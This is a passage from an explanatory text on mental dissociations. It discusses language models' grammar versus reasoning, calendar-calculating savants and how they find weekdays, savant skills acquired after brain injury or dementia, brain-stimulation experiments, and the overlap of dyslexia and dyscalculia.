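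Language models of that time were much better at grammar than at arithmetic. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might encounter, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones. Its profile was roughly the reverse of S.A.'s, who could hardly produce a phrase but got 19 of 20 additions right, some with three-digit numbers.

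The arithmetic results are now badly out of date. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, became widespread in 2025, and the leading systems of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics. Mahowald and colleagues doubted that learning to predict the next word would be enough for reasoning, but they never claimed that language models couldn't learn to reason. The recent progress is consistent with their view, because they expected developers to add other training or outside tools, and developers have since added both.

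They also suggested, more ambitiously, that a model with humanlike command of language would need separate mechanisms for form and for reasoning, whether designers built them in or they emerged in training. Good answers can't show that a model has separate mechanisms, because a system with one mechanism might give the same answers. A better test would be to disable the language units that AlKhamissi and his colleagues found and see whether the model can still reason. Language and reasoning may turn out to be less separable in reasoning models than in people, since the models do much of their working in sentences, while the three men wrote their intermediate steps in digits.

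Fluency is now almost useless for judging how well a model reasons. Mahowald and colleagues note that models were already writing grammatical English by GPT-2 in 2019, and that formal competence has since levelled off near the human standard. A leading model of 2026 is therefore only slightly better than GPT-2 at grammar but vastly better at mathematics. Among people, speech is a rough guide to reasoning because both vary from person to person and tend to vary together.

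## Savants who calculate calendar dates

Christopher's talent for languages is unusual even among savants. People with savant syndrome have a developmental condition, most often autism, and a skill far above their own general level. The skill is usually in music, art, arithmetic, memory for facts or calendar calculation, according to *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018). A calendar calculator can name the weekday of any date within some range of years, often in a few seconds. *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, by Kennedy and Squire, describes calendar calculators as the most common type of savant in autism. But only 3 of the 44 savants who answered Hughes and colleagues' questionnaires reported this skill, compared with 26 who reported exceptional memory.

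Definitions of a savant differ on how high the skill has to be. An autistic child who can barely hold a conversation but plays the piano as well as an average pupil has a skill that is high only compared with the child's other abilities. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2014) also describes savants who would be called prodigies or geniuses for their skill even if they had no disability. Definitions also differ on what the skill has to contrast with. Older ones required a low IQ, but many autistic people with such skills have average or higher IQs, so some newer ones require only serious difficulty in everyday life. A few people develop savant skills after a brain injury.

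### How common savant skills are

These choices largely explain why estimates for autistic people run from about 10 to over 70 per cent. In a 2009 study, Patricia Howlin and her colleagues required a skill to be above both the person's own general level and the population's. They studied 137 autistic people but did not have the same information about everyone. Of the 93 whose parents answered questions about special skills, 24 (26 per cent) had one. Of the 87 with detailed intelligence test results, 23 scored at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above their own average on one part of the test. Eight people met both criteria, so 39 of the 137 (28.5 per cent) had an exceptional ability of some kind. The true share may be higher, because people with missing information could qualify in only one way. Hughes and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of up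 to 37 per cent.

Looser definitions give higher figures. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* compares several studies. In one, parents of 125 autistic people reported that 42 per cent had a skill that was outstanding given their general functioning. Another found that 72.7 per cent of 100 teenagers had reading or mathematics scores very different from what their IQ would predict. This does not mean that many of them were better at either subject than their classmates. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, used parents' answers in a standard diagnostic interview and found a savant skill in 712 of 2,744 autistic children, or 26 per cent.

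### Finding a weekday

What was the weekday of 15 June 1987? For dates in the twentieth century, a standard rule is

$$w = \left(y + \left\lfloor \frac{y}{4} \right\rfloor + m + d\right) \bmod 7$$

Here $y$ is the last two digits of the year, $m$ a code for the month and $d$ the day of the month. The result $w$ is the remainder after dividing the total by seven, with 0 for Sunday, 1 for Monday and so on.

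An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so each year moves a date forward by one weekday, which is why the rule adds $y$. Each leap year moves it forward one more, and the second term counts the leap years. The month code is the number of days in the year before the month starts, minus whole weeks. There are 151 days before June, or 21 weeks and 4 days, so June's code is 4. (In a leap year, dates in January and February need one day less.) The sum for 15 June 1987 is 87 + 21 + 4 + 15 = 127, which is 18 weeks and one day, so the date was a Monday.

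There are easier ways to find the answer. Over 28 years, a date moves forward one weekday for each year and one more for each of the 7 leap years. The total is 35 weekdays, or exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats, and 15 June 2015 was also a Monday. Years such as 2100 break this pattern because they are divisible by four but are not leap years. The whole calendar still repeats every 400 years. A year also has only 14 possible calendars, because 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays and the year may or may not be a leap year.

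Other patterns hold within a year. In 2015, 1 March was a Sunday. June begins 92 days later, or 13 weeks and a day, so 1 June was a Monday. So was 15 June, two weeks later. Someone who knows a few such patterns needs very little arithmetic.

### Memory and calculation

In 1965 the American psychiatrist William Horwitz and his colleagues described identical twins, George and Charles, who were calendar calculators with low IQs. George gave correct weekdays for dates thousands of years away, although neither twin could reliably do simple sums. He can't have memorised them all from a printed calendar, because no printed calendar covers that range. But it is also hard to believe that he used the formula above when he struggled with addition. Kennedy and Squire add that many savants can also work in reverse, for example by giving the date of the second Monday in March 1983, which is awkward to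 do with the formula.

The psychologists Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin therefore looked for signs that savants use the calendar's patterns. In a 1984 study, they found that savants took longer to answer questions about more distant years. Some savants have stated the 28-year rule aloud, or repeatedly added 28 on paper until they reached a familiar year. Hughes and colleagues describe similar evidence from patterns within a year. In ordinary years, March and November begin on the same weekday, and calendar savants name the weekday of 1 November faster after a question about 1 March than after one about 1 September.

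This priming effect is good evidence that savants have picked up the patterns, but slower answers for distant years are ambiguous. Distant dates may take more calculation, or savants may have practised them less.

Marc Thioux and colleagues (2006) studied Donny, an autistic savant who could name the weekday of any date from year 1 to 9999, often in less than a second. They proposed that he had memorised the weekdays of many dates and used simple arithmetic to convert distant years into familiar ones. For 15 June 2387, for example, he could subtract 400 years and recall the weekday of 15 June 1987.

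In a 2009 study, Richard Cowan and Chris Frith tried to distinguish practice from calculation by scanning two savants' brains. Parietal areas active during mental arithmetic were also active during date questions, and more so for remote dates. Cowan and Frith concluded that the savants were calculating. The evidence is thin, because one savant moved his head too much for his arithmetic scans to be usable. Some parietal areas also belong to the multiple-demand network, so their greater activity for remote dates may only reflect greater effort.

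A savant may also use both memory and calculation. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, scanned Y.V., a man without autism who has postgraduate training in mathematics and can name the weekday for up to 93 dates in a minute. His usual method takes about four additions and three divisions per date. For recent and near-future dates, the most highly connected areas of his brain were mainly involved in vision and memory, while for remote dates they were mainly frontal. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent, he was right about 97 per cent of the near dates and 77 per cent of the remote ones. *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* describes a similar division in F.B., an autistic man of 24 who used rules for future dates and apparently memory for past ones.

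Other savants seem to rely almost entirely on memory. Kennedy and Squire asked a boy, D.G., and a man, R.N., well over a thousand date questions each. R.N. was right 78 per cent of the time for dates from 1971 to 1999 but only 16.5 per cent for 2008 to 2020, and guessing would give about 14 per cent. The calendars for 2008 to 2020 are the same as those for 1980 to 1992, which he knew well, so he evidently did not use the 28-year rule.

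D.G. learned the calendar for 1993 while the study was under way. At first he correctly answered 83 per cent of questions about the first day of a month, but only about a quarter of all questions about that year. If he had been counting forward from the first of the month, he should have got most other dates right. He did know how the weekdays of different dates in a year relate to each other, though. After hearing the weekdays of two dates from the same year, he correctly answered 78 of 79 questions about other dates in it, while R.N. did no better than chance.

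Kennedy and Squire suggest that both savants had memorised the 14 possible calendars. This fits D.G. well, but R.N. may instead have learned each year separately, since he could not work out the rest of a year from two of its dates.

### Why some people acquire the skill

Practice is the simplest explanation. In an experiment that Minati and Sigala describe, two students became much faster at mental calculation after at least 175 hours of training over three years. Many savants spend a lot of time on calendars, and their good memory is often limited to that subject. Heavey (1996), in *Memory in the Calendar Calculating Savant*, found that the strong memory of ten calendar calculators was specific to their talent. D.G. learned lists of dates better than three other children his age but was worse at learning sentences and numbers. By 15 he had lost interest in calendars and was memorising American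 highway maps.

But practice does not explain why someone would study calendars for years. Several theories point to traits common in autism. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues propose that sharp senses lead to close attention to detail, and a strong drive to find systems then leads people to look for "if this, then that" rules. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* applies a related theory, that autistic people are especially good at matching one regular structure to another. For example, an autistic man called F.C. matched the days of the week to musical notes, with C for Monday and D for Tuesday, and got 18 of 20 dates right. Others think that savants practise obsessively, or have more time and attention for a hobby because they are less occupied with other people.

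Hughes and colleagues compared these theories by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them and 31 people with neither. The savants reported more sensory sensitivity, a stronger drive to find systems and more technical and spatial interests than the other autistic people. They also scored higher on one of four measures of obsessive behaviour, the one covering worries and getting things "just right". The two autistic groups did not differ reliably in attention to detail or social skills. The social skills result counts against the theory that savants have more time because they pay less attention to people, but the attention to detail result was inconclusive.

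These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the savants classified themselves by saying they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population. Someone proud of being good with numbers may also be more likely to agree with the statement "I am fascinated by numbers". Hughes and colleagues found that people who reported more savant skills also scored higher on technical and spatial interests, which provides some validation, but both measures were self-reported. Howlin's study, which relied on other evidence, found no link between savant skills and repetitive behaviour, though it measured such behaviour with only a few questions.

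A second experiment tested learning directly, with an online lesson of about 35 minutes. It taught three patterns for dates in 2015 to 13 autistic savants (none of them calendar calculators), 10 other autistic people and 35 people without autism. The savants were no more accurate than the other groups, which is evidence against a general gift for spotting such patterns, at least in the short term. But they took longer on the harder questions, about 18 seconds compared with 12 in each of the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers carefully, though they may have found the task harder.

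People without autism got about three quarters of the answers right after this one lesson. They knew only one year's calendar and took over ten seconds per date, so they were nowhere near as good as Donny. But with enough practice, people without a disability can match savants. The education magazine Tes reports that a mathematics professor at Princeton was faster than all but one of six savants, and equalled the best of them on dates up to the year 820,000. He was worse at listing years in which 1 March falls on a Wednesday, which the more able savants could do easily.

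### Twins, prime numbers and other anecdotes

The neurologist Oliver Sacks later met the twins Horwitz had studied, and called them John and Michael in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. He describes them exchanging six-digit prime numbers (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves) for pleasure. Sacks joined in with primes from a book that he said went up to ten digits, and the twins replied with longer numbers, eventually reaching twenty digits. No known method would let anyone test numbers that large in their head.

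Yamaguchi (2006) pointed out that the book could hardly have existed as Sacks described it. There are 455,052,511 primes of up to ten digits, so a complete list in a thousand pages would need about 455,000 on each page. When Yamaguchi asked him, Sacks replied that the book was lost and might have covered only smaller numbers, perhaps up to eight digits. Sacks acknowledged that nobody had checked the twenty-digit numbers. Yamaguchi still believes that the twins had exceptional abilities with numbers.

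In a later paper, *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, he suggests that the less extreme feats may have come from incomplete trial division: dividing a number by some small primes and accepting it as prime if none divides it evenly. About one in 13 six-digit numbers is prime, but among those not divisible by any prime up to 31, about half are. The method would therefore produce many real primes but also many mistakes, and Sacks's account has no controlled record of how many mistakes the twins made.

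*Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* argues that many publications call someone a savant without solid proof. It discusses Daniel Tammet, who is famous for reciting long decimals and says he sees numbers as landscapes. Ronald Doerfler, himself a mental calculator, timed Tammet as he recited the result of dividing 13 by 97. The digits of this fraction repeat after 96 places, and people who perform such calculations often memorise the digits in blocks. Tammet slowed down between blocks, as someone reciting from memory would. The controlled tests of calendar savants do not have this problem, because the researchers chose the dates and checked every answer.

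### A narrow skill and a disputed label

Iavarone, Patruno and colleagues (2007) describe one of the clearest dissociations in *Brief Report*. L.E., an autistic man of 18, had severe deficits in every area of thinking they tested and little explicit knowledge of how the calendar works. Yet he could name the weekday for dates in past and future decades far more accurately than chance, and most of his wrong answers were only one day out. This skill therefore does not require high general ability. It may still require some, since nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 in Howlin's study had a savant skill.

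It is harder to say how exceptional the skill is. The usual test for a dissociation compares a person with a healthy average on both tasks, but most healthy people have never practised naming weekdays, while a savant has practised for years. People who have practised, such as Y.V. and the professor, are a fairer comparison, and they can do about as well. Savants also don't need a special calendar module, because remembering dates, adding small numbers and knowing a few repeating patterns would be enough. The unusual part is that people who find most mental tasks very difficult combine these skills, often without being taught, and keep practising until they are fast.

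Some critics object to treating savants as a medical category. The music theorist Joseph Straus argued in 2014 that doctors and the public created the category by treating as a symptom what they would call talent in anyone else. He prefers to speak of autistic people who are good at things. Laurent Mottron, Michelle Dawson and other researchers see such skills as a natural result of how autistic people perceive and learn. Dawson and her colleagues reported in 2007 that autistic children scored much higher on Raven's matrices than on a standard intelligence test, so standard tests may underestimate some savants' general ability.

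Hughes and colleagues conclude that autistic savants are a legitimate subgroup of autistic people. Their questionnaires support this only modestly, because the two groups differed in degree on traits that are common throughout autism. Most participants had been diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism without intellectual disability, so many would not have counted as savants under the older definition. Straus's objection to the label therefore has some merit, but it does not affect the finding that L.E. could name weekdays despite doing badly on every other kind of test.

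## Savant abilities that appear after brain injury

Most savants show their skill in childhood, but some people reportedly acquired one after a blow to the head, a stroke or the start of dementia. Unlike H.M. and D.F., who only lost abilities, these people seem to have gained one. The usual argument from double dissociations assumes that having less of a mental process never improves performance, so a real gain from brain damage would be an exception. It would also suggest that the skill was already there before the damage.

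### Reports from individuals

The largest collection of cases is a registry that Treffert began in the 1980s. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) counted 319 savants in it. According to Treffert and Ries, 287 of them had a skill dating from early childhood and 32 (10 per cent) had an acquired one. Treffert wrote in Scientific American's *Accidental Genius* that he knew of 91 acquired cases by 2018.

Treffert learned of these people when they or their families wrote to him, or when he read about them in the news, not through a systematic search, so the registry cannot show how common acquired savants are. He did not formally check what they told him, and the registry lists extrasensory perception as the main skill of about 1 per cent of the childhood savants. The registry also cannot show that the injuries caused the skills, because millions of people injure their heads every year and some of them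 would have taken up painting or the piano anyway. At most, such reports show that the phenomenon is worth investigating.

Treffert and Ries also describe 11 people who reported a sudden savant skill, usually in art, without a brain injury. If people report such skills without an injury, the injury in other reports may sometimes be a coincidence. Treffert and Ries define these "sudden savants" as having no earlier interest in the skill, but three of the 11 said they had one. Six spent more than three hours a day on their new skill, and ten said they had improved over time.

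Orlando Serrell was ten when a baseball knocked him unconscious. According to Treffert, he has since been able to give the weekday of any date after the accident and recall that day's weather. Treffert also says that brain scans at Columbia University confirmed that Serrell calculates unconsciously rather than remembering, but he cites no publication. That Serrell can only do this for dates after the accident suggests memory, because someone who calculated weekdays could do it just as well for earlier dates. Serrell may have an exceptional memory for days he has lived through, but his case is weak evidence that the injury caused it.

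Jason Padgett's case is better documented. After a mugging in 2002 left him with a severe concussion, he began to see geometric images, which he drew by hand in great detail. In *Seeing mathematics*, Brogaard, Vanni and Silvanto (2013) found that Padgett, whom they call J.P., had a form of synaesthesia, in which one kind of experience automatically sets off another. Certain formulas made him see geometric figures, and these formulas produced stronger responses than others in parts of his left temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. According to Live Science's *A Beautiful Mind*, the synaesthesia faded or disappeared when the team applied magnetic pulses to the most active parietal areas.

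This is good evidence that Padgett really sees the images, but not that he has a gift for mathematics. The Live Science headline calls him a "math genius", but Treffert reports that he later took advanced courses to understand the figures he was drawing. The location of the activity also fits poorly with Treffert's view that acquired skills usually arise when damage to the left half of the brain releases abilities in the right.

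### People with dementia who begin to make art

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that destroy the frontal and temporal lobes. One of them is semantic dementia, in which people lose the meanings of words. In the 1990s the neurologist Bruce Miller and his colleagues began to describe patients who took up art or music as their dementia developed, and eventually collected 12 cases. In 1998 they suggested that loss of function in the front of the left temporal lobe may improve artistic and musical skills. Neurologists call such a gain from damage paradoxical facilitation.

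In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 689 patients at a San Francisco clinic for people who had developed new artistic skills, made much more art than before or changed their style. They found 17, or 2.5 per cent. Eight of the 17 were among the 120 patients with semantic dementia, a rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent among the other patients. For most of the 17, the change began at about the time of their first symptoms, and for four it began earlier.

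Only eight of the 17, or about one in 86 of all the patients studied, had no earlier interest in the arts. Seven had some interest, and two were already artists. The study gives no figure for healthy people in their sixties who take up art, so some of these patients might have done so without the disease. The rate was higher in semantic dementia than in other forms of frontotemporal dementia, which suggests that the disease plays a part. However, those other forms often cause apathy, which may discourage people from starting a hobby.

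The researchers did not rate the quality of the art. On a test of copying a complex figure, the 17 new artists averaged 15.3 out of a possible 17, and 51 similar patients who had not taken up art averaged 14.6, which was not a significant difference. The test therefore provides no evidence that the new artists had become unusually good at drawing, but it may have been too easy to reveal a talent, since both averages were close to the maximum.

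To look for a mechanism, Friedberg and colleagues identified the most shrunken 1 per cent of each patient's brain. They then used scans of 175 healthy people to see how activity in those areas normally relates to activity elsewhere. In all 17 cases, activity in the shrunken areas normally moves in the opposite direction to activity in a visual region at the back of the brain. This region is part of the dorsal stream, which helps to guide the hand. Damage to the shrunken areas might therefore free the visual region from inhibition. But the same pattern appeared in 45 of the 51 patients who made no art, and a direct comparison found no difference between the groups. If the disease does free this region, that is not enough to turn someone into an artist. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the person may also need a latent talent or an encouraging environment.

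One woman had scans 14 months apart, before and after she began to make art. Energy use in the visual region rose from the healthy average to about 0.8 standard deviations above it, while it fell in her frontal and temporal lobes. This is the most direct evidence of release, but it comes from one person, and months of drawing might also make a visual region more active. Across the group, new artists with more tissue in the visual region also tended to have more in the area that controls the right hand, which was not true of the other patients. Friedberg and colleagues say this could be a result of practice or a lifelong trait.

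Didic, De Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, describe a patient who seems to have changed mainly in motivation. Patrick, a physiotherapist who fell ill at 53, collected shells and scraps of metal from beaches and bins and attached them to hats, shoes and clothes. His visual and spatial abilities were intact when he first saw the doctors. Didic and colleagues think the disease weakened the influence of social rules on his behaviour and strengthened his inner drives, which gave him a craving to make things.

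Some researchers doubt that this kind of art is creative at all. Souza, Volle and colleagues compared 17 patients with 17 healthy people in *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (2009), then published *Poor creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (2010). However, their patients had the frontal form of the disease, while nearly half of the new artists in San Francisco had semantic dementia. Location seems to matter in other brain injuries too. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* describes patients who did worse on creativity tests after damage to the side of the frontal lobe and others who did better after damage to its tip, which suggests that brain damage can improve some test scores even though it rarely produces an artist.

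### Are savant skills hidden in everyone?

Allan Snyder, of the University of Sydney, argues in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009) that savant skills are latent in everyone. On his account, every brain registers raw detail, such as the exact angles and shading in a scene, and packages it into concepts. Once we recognise a horse, the concept suppresses the details that produced it, which is why most of us cannot draw a realistic horse without training. Snyder proposes that this suppression fails in savants, giving them "privileged access" to the raw information.

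If the hypothesis is correct, an acquired skill should appear suddenly and without practice, even in people who had no earlier interest in it, and it should fade if the brain recovers. Savants should be better at copying than at inventing, and they should make fewer mistakes that come from expectation, such as false memories. It should also be possible to briefly give healthy people some savant skill by reducing activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, which is important for concepts and is damaged early in semantic dementia.

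Snyder supports the first prediction with reports that savants' gifts appear without training and do not improve with practice. But the calendar savant D.G. learned the weekdays of 1993 gradually while Kennedy and Squire were studying him. The calendar is also a human convention, so nobody who had never studied calendars could know the weekday of a date through their senses.

Evidence from music is also hard to reconcile with privileged access. *Where do Savant Skills Come From?*, by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in Scientific American, describes a study of N.P., an autistic musician with an IQ of about 60. After hearing an unfamiliar melodic piece no more than four times, N.P. played it back almost perfectly, while professional pianists did less than half as well. A professional pianist did better than he did on a piece that had fewer notes but no conventional key. If N.P. had been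 working from raw sound, the second piece should have been at least as easy as the first. He seems to have relied instead on a thorough knowledge of how conventional music works.

Art by people with semantic dementia raises a similar problem for Snyder's hypothesis, which would lead us to expect more detail from people who are losing their concepts. Two of the San Francisco patients made sculptures of animals that lacked the features of any particular species.

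### Experiments with magnets and electric current

Stimulation experiments can test the hypothesis more directly than case reports, because a change in drawing ability that appears within 15 minutes and fades within an hour can't be the result of learning. Snyder and his colleagues reported the first such experiment in *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003). They held a magnetic coil against the heads of 11 male students for 15 minutes and delivered slow pulses, which temporarily reduce activity in the area underneath. The students had one minute to draw a dog, a horse or a face from memory. They did this before, during and just after the stimulation, and again 45 minutes later. They also read proverbs that contained a repeated word, such as "the the", which people usually overlook.

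Drawing style changed markedly in four of the 11 students, and two of those four also became better at noticing the repeated words. Eight of the students also had a session of sham stimulation, with no active pulses. These eight included only two of the four whose drawings had changed, and those two did not change their style in the sham session. A change in style is not necessarily an improvement, and two of 11 students could easily have become better at proofreading by chance.

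*Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain* (Young, Ridding and Morrell, 2004) tested a wider range of skills, including memory, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculation, and reported improvements during stimulation in five of 17 people. But people who take many tests more than once will usually improve on some of them by chance, so this result is hard to interpret.

The 2006 experiment on estimating numbers had a better design. Snyder's team showed 12 people between 50 and 150 dots for a second and a half, too briefly to count them. Each person made 20 guesses before the pulses, 20 just after and 20 an hour later, and did the same with sham stimulation. Ten of the 12 became more accurate just after the real pulses. Eight of those ten had become less accurate again an hour later, and none of the eight showed this pattern in the sham session.

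Snyder reports that such a result would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If each of the three sets of guesses is equally likely to be a person's best, the chance of doing best just after the real pulses but not just after the sham is

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{2}{9}$$

The chance that at least eight of 12 people do so is then about 1 in 800. This figure is meaningful only if the researchers chose the pattern before they saw the results. Real pulses near the temple can also make muscles twitch, so some participants may have known which session was real.

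In a 2009 experiment on 14 people, Snyder's group also reported 36 per cent fewer false memories after stimulation, with no loss of true ones. Snyder called the evidence preliminary and said independent researchers needed to replicate it.

In the most famous experiment, from 2012, Richard Chi and Snyder used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the left anterior temporal lobe and increase it in the right. Participants tried to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people fail at this puzzle because they keep their lines inside the square. Chi and Snyder reported that 14 of 33 people solved it with the current on, compared with none of 29 who had sham stimulation.

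*Brain stimulation to solve impossible problems?* (2012), a post by the neuroscientist Chris Chambers on his blog NeuroChambers, points out serious flaws in Chi and Snyder's study. The main experiment had only 11 people in each group, and Chi and Snyder added another 11 participants without explaining how they had tested them. They also used no other task to check whether the current simply made people more alert. Chambers also objects to the one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and gave a p-value of 0.018. That matters less, because the figure corresponds to five solvers in one group and none in the other, and a two-tailed test would still give 0.035. But the result is fragile, because with one fewer solver the two-tailed p-value would have been 0.09.

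Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem* and did not reproduce the result. In their first study, 1 of 24 people solved the puzzle with the current and 1 of 26 without it. In a second study, which followed the original procedure more closely, 2 of 13 people in each group solved it. Across both studies, 3 of 37 people solved it with the current and 3 of 39 without. If the current enabled 42 per cent of people to solve the puzzle, 3 or fewer successes in 37 would occur only about six times in a million. A much smaller benefit is still possible, because the studies had too few people to reliably detect an improvement of ten percentage points.

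Other researchers have also failed to find benefits from this kind of current. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues, in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, found no significant effect on verbal puzzles that require insight. *Limits to tDCS effects in language* (2016) reports four experiments, with 17 to 20 people each, in which stimulating the frontal or temporal lobe had no effect on naming or reading. Jiang, Jones and von Bastian, in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*, published their plan in advance and found no improvement. These studies make it harder to trust a surprising result from a dozen people, but they do not refute the experiment with dots, because they used different tasks and sometimes different brain areas, and none used magnetic pulses.

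### Hidden skill or fast learning

Compulsive practice probably explains much of what these cases have in common. The surgeon Tony Cicoria, for example, became obsessed with classical music after lightning struck him in 1994, and only then began to play and compose it. Kaufman thinks savants in general learn as other people do, by unconsciously picking up patterns over many hours, and that their skill seems to come from nowhere because nobody notices the learning. An injury that creates an obsession could start the same process in an adult.

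A loss of social inhibition might also help, by making people less embarrassed to show what they make. But disinhibited behaviour was no more common among the San Francisco artists (9 of 17) than among the other patients (38 of 51). The patients who already had an interest in art could plausibly have had earlier skill that went unnoticed. Treffert also proposes that the brain forms new connections after an injury, and that these release dormant abilities. This may be true, but ordinary learning changes connections too, so evidence of rewiring would not show that the skill was there before.

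Release would be best distinguished from learning by measuring a skill from the first attempt. A released skill should be high at once and change little, while a learned one should start low and improve with practice. Reports collected years later cannot show which pattern occurred. Researchers could give drawing tests to people newly diagnosed with semantic dementia, repeat them every few months and record how many hours each person spends on art. If the San Francisco rate is typical, about ten of 150 patients would take up art or change how they make it, though a few might have started before the first test.

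A quicker test for someone with a new calendar skill would be to teach them an invented calendar, perhaps with a nine-day week. Nobody can have hidden knowledge of it, so a person who soon became fast and accurate with it would have to be learning quickly.

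## Dyslexia and dyscalculia: specific disorders that often occur together

Some children struggle for years to read words that their classmates recognise at a glance, although they have had the same lessons and do well in other subjects. Others have similar trouble with arithmetic. Psychologists call the reading problem developmental dyslexia and the arithmetic problem dyscalculia. *Specificity, Co-Occurrence, and Growth* gives estimates of 5 to 17 per cent of children for reading disability and 4 to 8 per cent for mathematics disability. Unlike K.T. and W.B., who lost part of a reading skill they had already learned, children with dyslexia have trouble learning to read.

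Dyslexia and dyscalculia are specific learning disorders, which means the child's reading or arithmetic is far below what their schooling and other abilities would suggest. They look like dissociations that arise without a brain injury. But many more children have both disorders than would be expected by chance, so their causes are probably related.

### Defining dyslexia without an IQ gap

In 1968 the World Federation of Neurology defined dyslexia as a child's failure to read, write and spell at the level that matches their intellectual abilities. In practice, testers looked for a gap between IQ and reading. *Toward a consensus on dyslexia* (Carroll, Holden and colleagues, 2025) describes how this approach lost support. Keith Stanovich and Linda Siegel argued in the 1990s that poor readers have the same underlying trouble with the sounds of words whether or not their IQ is higher than their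 reading score. Requiring this gap would therefore deny help to some children who have the same problem as those who qualify.

Diagnosing dyslexia by a simple gap between IQ and reading scores also favours children with high IQs. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.5 and both scales average 100. A child with an IQ of 130 would be expected to score 115 in reading, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the distance from the average. If the child scores 105, the gap from IQ is 25 points, but the score is only 10 points below expectation. A child with an IQ of 85 would be expected to score about 92, so a reading score of 75 is about 17 points below expectation, although the gap from IQ is only 10. A rule that requires a 20-point gap would select the better reader and miss the worse one. It would also make every case of dyslexia a dissociation by definition, so the diagnosis could not count as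 evidence that reading and intelligence can separate.

Carroll and her colleagues looked for a definition of dyslexia that most experts could accept. They asked 58 people, including researchers, specialist teachers, psychologists and people with dyslexia, to rate 55 statements anonymously, then revised the statements and asked again. Statements needed 80 per cent agreement to pass, and nine of those that passed make up the definition. It describes dyslexia as a set of processing difficulties that affect how people learn to read and spell. Some or all of a person's literacy skills are weaker than expected for their age, teaching and other attainments, and the key markers in every language are poor spelling and a lack of reading fluency. The difficulties vary continuously in severity, have many genetic and environmental causes and often occur alongside other disorders, including dyscalculia.

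The panel had the most difficulty agreeing about IQ. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a gap between IQ and reading may be a sign of dyslexia but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, still requires reading to be below what a person's age and intellectual ability would suggest, while the American manual, DSM-5, has moved away from requiring such a gap.

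Morsanyi, Paracchini and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Improved Understanding of Dyslexia*, welcome the new definition but point out that it gives no cut-off, so different research groups may go on studying different sets of children under the name "dyslexia". They also object to "standard teaching", because the quality of reading lessons varies greatly between schools and countries. A child who reads badly after poor lessons may not have a disorder.

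### Children with only one of the disorders

*Dyslexia and dyscalculia* (Landerl, Fussenegger and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that the two disorders are separable. The study compared 21 children with dyslexia, 20 with dyscalculia, 26 with both and 42 with neither, all aged eight to ten. One set of tests measured phonological awareness, the ability to notice and manipulate the sounds in words, which a child needs to say "cat" without its first sound. Another set measured basic number skills, such as judging which of two quantities is larger.

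The researchers found a phonological deficit only in children with dyslexia and a deficit in processing quantities only in children with dyscalculia. Children with both disorders had both deficits. This is a double dissociation between groups, so one test being harder than the other cannot explain these results.

Low general ability does not seem to explain dyscalculia either. In *Developmental dyscalculia and basic numerical capacities* (2004), Landerl, Anna Bevan and Brian Butterworth found that children with dyscalculia alone did badly on basic number tasks although their IQ, vocabulary and working memory were in the high average range.

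Landerl and colleagues concluded in 2009 that dyslexia comes from a phonological deficit and dyscalculia from a deficient number module. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. With 20 children in one group and 42 in the comparison group, a study will miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The children with dyscalculia alone may therefore have had a mild phonological weakness that the tests didn't detect.

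A similar problem affects the finding that the deficits of children with both disorders were simply the sum of those seen in each disorder alone. Viesel-Nordmeyer, Reuber and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Profiles of Children with Isolated and Comorbid Learning Difficulties*, calculate that a study needs 128 children to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized departure from this sum, and 787 to detect a small one. Landerl's study had 109. To find 787 suitable children, researchers would have to screen about 10,000.

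Viesel-Nordmeyer and colleagues instead combined 74 studies. In reading and mathematics, the deficits of children with both disorders equaled the sum of the separate deficits. There was some evidence that their deficits were smaller than the sum in executive functions, which are general skills such as working memory, attention and the ability to suppress a habitual response. Suppose children with either disorder alone score half a standard deviation below average on working memory. Adding the two deficits would put children with both disorders a full standard deviation below average, but they might be only 0.7 below. We would expect this if the same weakness contributes to both disorders, because adding the deficits counts that weakness twice.

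Many children have only one of the two disorders, but there is no sharp line between having one and having both. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of co-occurring math difficulties in dyslexia* (2023) reports on 86 children with a reading disability. Of these, 35 per cent had no difficulty with mathematics, 43 per cent had a mathematics disability, and 22 per cent were possibly vulnerable in mathematics. A slightly different cut-off could move some of the possibly vulnerable children into another group.

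### Comparing the overlap with chance

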